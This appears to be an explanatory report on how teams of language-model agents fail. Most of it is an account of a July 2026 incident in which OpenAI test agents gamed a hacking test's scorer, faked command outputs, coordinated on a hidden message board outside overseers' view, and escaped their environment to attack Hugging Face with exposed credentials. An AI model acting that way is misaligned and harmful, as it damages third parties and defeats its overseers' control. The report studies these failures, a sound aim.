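Real chains can do better than this calculation suggests, since some mistakes are harmless and later agents may correct others. But they still fall far short of the standard for safety-critical tasks. Sifakis puts the acceptable rate for such tasks at about one failure per 100 million hours, and argues that AI components can't currently achieve it.

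### Copies of one model

A checker helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Developers often build the whole team from copies of one model and give each copy a different role. The copies have learned from the same training data, so a question that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Making one copy the checker adds nothing to what it has learned. Even different models could make the same mistake if they read the same faulty web page.

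If half of the mistakes in the ten-step chain come from a weakness that the checker shares, the checker catches 40 per cent of all mistakes instead of 80, and the chain succeeds 73 per cent of the time instead of 89. Even 73 per cent is optimistic, because the agent may repeat the mistake on its second attempt.

Voting, like cross-checking between sensors, can't correct mistakes that the agents share. If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and half of each one's mistakes come from a shared cause, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding more copies can't bring the majority's error rate below 5 per cent.

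*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls the weakness that agents share from training *monoculture collapse*. It also warns of *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes and reach a false consensus. Both risks are plausible, but the paper, which is written for organisations that run their own agents, does not measure how often either occurs. Having agents answer before they see one another's answers would reduce conformity but would not fix a shared weakness.

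Early results from using several different models as a remedy are not encouraging. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. A weaker model makes more mistakes, even if they may differ from the stronger model's. The test was small, and it measured only success, not how far the models' mistakes overlapped.

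### Reading the records of failed teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside a team before it fails. The researchers collected *traces*, complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams, and six human experts helped label them. According to the conference version, the researchers developed their list of failures from a close study of 150 traces and then published more than 1,600 labelled ones. The annotators agreed well, scoring 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But a trace can contain several mistakes, so agreement on which ones it contains does not prove which one caused the team to fail.

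*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the list, which has 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group is poor system design, where agents depart from their task or role, or have no clear condition for stopping. Some of Anthropic's early agents, for example, searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist.

*Inter-agent misalignment* means that agents stop working together properly. They may ignore one another's messages, drift from the task or restart a conversation that was nearly finished. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which agents criticised one another's estimates and, under pressure to agree, abandoned a correct minority view.

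The remaining group covers missing or inadequate checks. In the same experiment, agents worked in sequence on another question. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, yet the team still produced a confident probability.

### Do newer models fail in the same ways?

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026). The study covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, ranging from legal work and customer service to auctions, with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files, whereas the agents studied by Cemri and colleagues worked together for one user.

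Many of the failures are still similar. Agents with a full directory of colleagues often contacted none of them unless the task specified which one had the missing document. In one antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. Lead agents also often submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams.

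The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites, and recorded "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. This resembles the copied radar report, since the lead counted four sources but had received them all from one agent.

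Better models have therefore not eliminated failures of communication and checking, and it is unclear whether they have made these failures rarer. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on AI agents to label the traces, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often. They also ran each company's models mainly in software designed for those models, so they can't fully separate the models' faults from the software's.

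Scores for the finished work did not reflect many of these problems. In one test, two agents negotiated compensation for a service failure and filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure and scored only four out of ten for its conduct.

### How false and malicious content spreads

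A team can accept one agent's false statement as fact if nobody tests it. In one scenario, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages by typing commands. The other agents accepted the report, and the team stopped trying to get online.

Whether a false claim spreads depends on how many agents receive it and how many of them accept it. If each agent that accepts the claim passes it to five others, and each of those accepts it 30 per cent of the time, every acceptance leads to 1.5 more on average, and the claim spreads until there are no new agents to receive it. If checking lowers the rate to 10 per cent, every acceptance leads to only 0.5 more on average, and the claim soon dies out. A shared memory would speed up the spread.

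An attacker's instructions could travel by the same routes. A worker agent that reads a malicious web page might include the page's instructions in its summary, and the orchestrator would receive them as a message from its own worker. The orchestrator never sees the page, so it is less likely than the worker to notice that something is wrong.

One scenario in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, which did not include outside attackers, shows why a warning may not be enough. An agent reviewing a software release found a malicious package and sent the message "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped the software anyway. The reviewer could only send messages, and nothing in the system made its verdict binding.

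The study found that agents' claims were checked against the facts only where the software forced a check, for instance by comparing two results and stopping if they differed. Developers could treat a security reviewer's verdict the same way. They could also keep dangerous tools away from agents that read untrusted text, so that an agent browsing the web can't make payments. Neither measure depends on a model recognising an attack.

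### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as in the antitrust case with the missing report.

*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although they could all have gained from cooperating. In the contract negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, 73 of 175 valid agreements could have been changed to leave at least one side better off and neither worse off.

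In *collusion*, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. When prompts encouraged collusion, some models acting as buyers colluded in almost every simulated market, while others consistently refused. None colluded without such a prompt. This result is only partly reassuring, because a simulated market gives agents few chances to find other ways of cooperating, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack that nobody had designed.

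Agents that miscoordinate usually need more information about one another and better communication channels, but those channels would also make collusion easier. Changing the rules may be safer than relying on agents to behave well. In one simulated auction, agents submitted sealed bids and the highest authorised bid won, so a deceptive buyer gained nothing by misleading the others.

### Will better models make teams unnecessary?

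In his blog post *Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that Anthropic's account of its research system changed his mind about teams of agents. He had long doubted that they were worth the complication, because one carefully written prompt to a leading model usually produced something useful.

In a statistical model by Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent can complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination remains. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that teams helped less as models improved. Similarly, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

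The 45 per cent threshold is only a tendency. OpenAI's models were above it on the financial tasks, completing 46.5 per cent alone, yet they completed 79 per cent with an orchestrator. The statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of held-out cases. Whether a single agent passes the threshold also depends on the task as much as on the language model. As single agents get better at today's tasks, people may give them harder ones, on which they again succeed less than half the time.

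Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even organisations of capable people can fail badly if their structure is flawed. The results from 2026 are consistent with this, since much newer models still failed to check one another's claims. This argument explains why existing teams fail, but a developer who can use one agent instead avoids having to organise a team.

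For a single job with one owner, the evidence favours starting with one agent and adding others when the work divides into independent parts or has to finish quickly. Many future teams may instead form when separately built agents have to work together. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose personnel, computer and finance departments each automate their own work. When a new employee arrives, the three agents have to coordinate. One very capable model could replace all three, but only if it had access to personnel files, passwords and the payroll, and a single mistake or attack could then affect them all. Two companies negotiating a contract would have even less reason to share an agent, because each would have to give the agent the price it hoped to keep secret.

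## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: coordination that nobody designed

In July 2026, about 1,200 language-model agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut out the intruders without knowing who they were. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

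The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the second report with one from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each one received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

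Some ExploitGym tasks, 30 to 40 per cent according to the test's developers, are impossible because the vulnerability does not lead to the flag. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, have never been solved by any model. Both figures could be right if models obtained some of the flags by other routes. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more computing for reasoning were also more likely to take part in the discussion.

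### How one note became a board

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal service for installing software, and late on 8 July it left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents had started another board elsewhere in the service about five hours earlier, but it attracted far less traffic.

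The notes had become a shared message board, and any agent that found the list of messages could start posting immediately. Most of the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which METR thinks may explain how they understood terse messages that made little sense to outsiders.

Within an hour, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed the method on its own task. Every agent on the board could then have passed. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check. The agents spread this belief through the board as efficiently as the working method, and warned newcomers not to look at the flags in case it spoiled their records. Much of their later work, including the attack,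 was meant to get around the check they believed was there.

The agents corrected some of their errors. When one blamed memory faults for unexplained restarts of the agents' computers, others posted counterexamples and the idea lost support. Agents also checked one another's technical results by reproducing them, unlike the designed teams that accepted factual claims without checking the source. A false belief about the scorer was harder to test, because the scorer ran only after an agent had finished. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. One of these experiments revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but the false belief persisted.

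### Leaders, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent introduced itself that had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and this successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it issued about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. The recipients often passed work on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

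Leaders therefore emerged, but the group did not depend on any one of them. The successor's share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July as other coordinators became more active, and the successor was not a main organiser of the attack. No person or program had appointed these leaders, who resembled orchestrators in a changing hierarchy built on the board.

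The agents also developed rules for managing shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to wait before changing it, or veto a plan. When one shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when an agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and went ahead when none did.

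Some of the rules dealt with weaknesses of the board. When the list of messages grew too long to read easily, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and the second version caught on. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, which served much the same purpose as IFF on aircraft. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and the board held 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

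METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### How 700 agents came to join

The attack grew out of the attempt to fool the scorer. On 9 July the founder came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. Another agent found some the next day and posted them. The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to get out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Early on 11 July the agent that had found the credentials reported its first success there, a second agent reproduced it, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join.

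METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
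| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment, which suggests that most joined because they had read about the others' progress. The board showed each agent what was currently working and what still needed doing, so the attack could grow without a commander.

Whether an agent joined the attack depended mostly on whether it had found the board and was still running. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the company's credentials. Many noted that the attack was outside their task but continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing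 it. We should continue."

A veto did stop one plan. An agent asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The objector appears to have been the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials. This check depended on an agent objecting, and few objected to the attack.

No agent alerted a person. METR's search found between three and six that considered doing so, and one of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

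### What METR could and could not infer

METR inferred the agents' aims from their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The text is good evidence of the plans the agents were following, because the investigators could compare it with what the agents did next, but it is weaker evidence of why they adopted those plans.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators did not check the classifications in the table closely. In at least 96 of the records, agents had faked command outputs, although those METR found were small, obvious tests.

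Many of the agents that volunteered to risk their own tasks for others assumed that they had already spoiled their records, so they had little to lose. This makes their behaviour less clearly altruistic, though some described it as altruism. OpenAI's explanation is that its models had learned to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, carried the habit over to improvised channels, and were then rewarded for it in training. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but METR did not examine the training and so could not test the explanation.

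### Nine days to attribution

| Date | Human response |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents using a board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
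| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its finding |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model and models derived from it |

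The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In less than 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several parts of the company's systems. OpenAI took roughly 15 times as long to find out they were responsible.

Hugging Face contained the attack before anyone had explained it, because it could revoke access without knowing who was using it. The attack had already shrunk at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. Neither report attributes this to a person.

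Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had to compare their records to see that they were investigating the same event.

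OpenAI lost more time before the attack than after it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance when the company rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the messages but did not change what the model had learned in training. By the day after testing resumed, agents were leaving one another messages again. On 19 July, after the original agents had been stopped, agents running on a different model found material that the July attackers had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access there.

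OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines chains of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own claim, and detecting a known incident in hindsight is easier than detecting a new one. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That limit suits the speed of the agents, since the main board took three hours to reach about 50 participants.

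### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both reports attribute most of the activity to the research model and cite impossible tasks as a major cause. They also agree that the agents aimed most of their deception at automated checks and seldom tried to deceive people.

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's technical account takes a similar view, and one of its contributors said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concludes that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, since the agents could already produce the flags and many had decided that no legitimate solution existed. The accounts may differ partly in wording, because records of earlier attempts could reveal both a solution and how the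 scorer had treated it.

OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", but METR found that the group never discovered a general way to fool the scorer. By "objectives", OpenAI may mean the break-in itself. OpenAI also reports that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors saw, while METR found faked outputs in the records OpenAI had given it. The two may be describing different logs, but neither report makes this clear. A smaller discrepancy is that METR counts two credentials posted on 10 July and OpenAI counts 14.

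OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by an unusual combination of circumstances. The scale was unusual, but OpenAI's own evidence shows message boards since May and worsening behaviour during training, which suggests that something similar could happen again.

Publications since then have mostly interpreted the same evidence. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised the findings the next day and repeated that the investigators had not assessed OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. Another investigator, in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and wrote that it might be the last.
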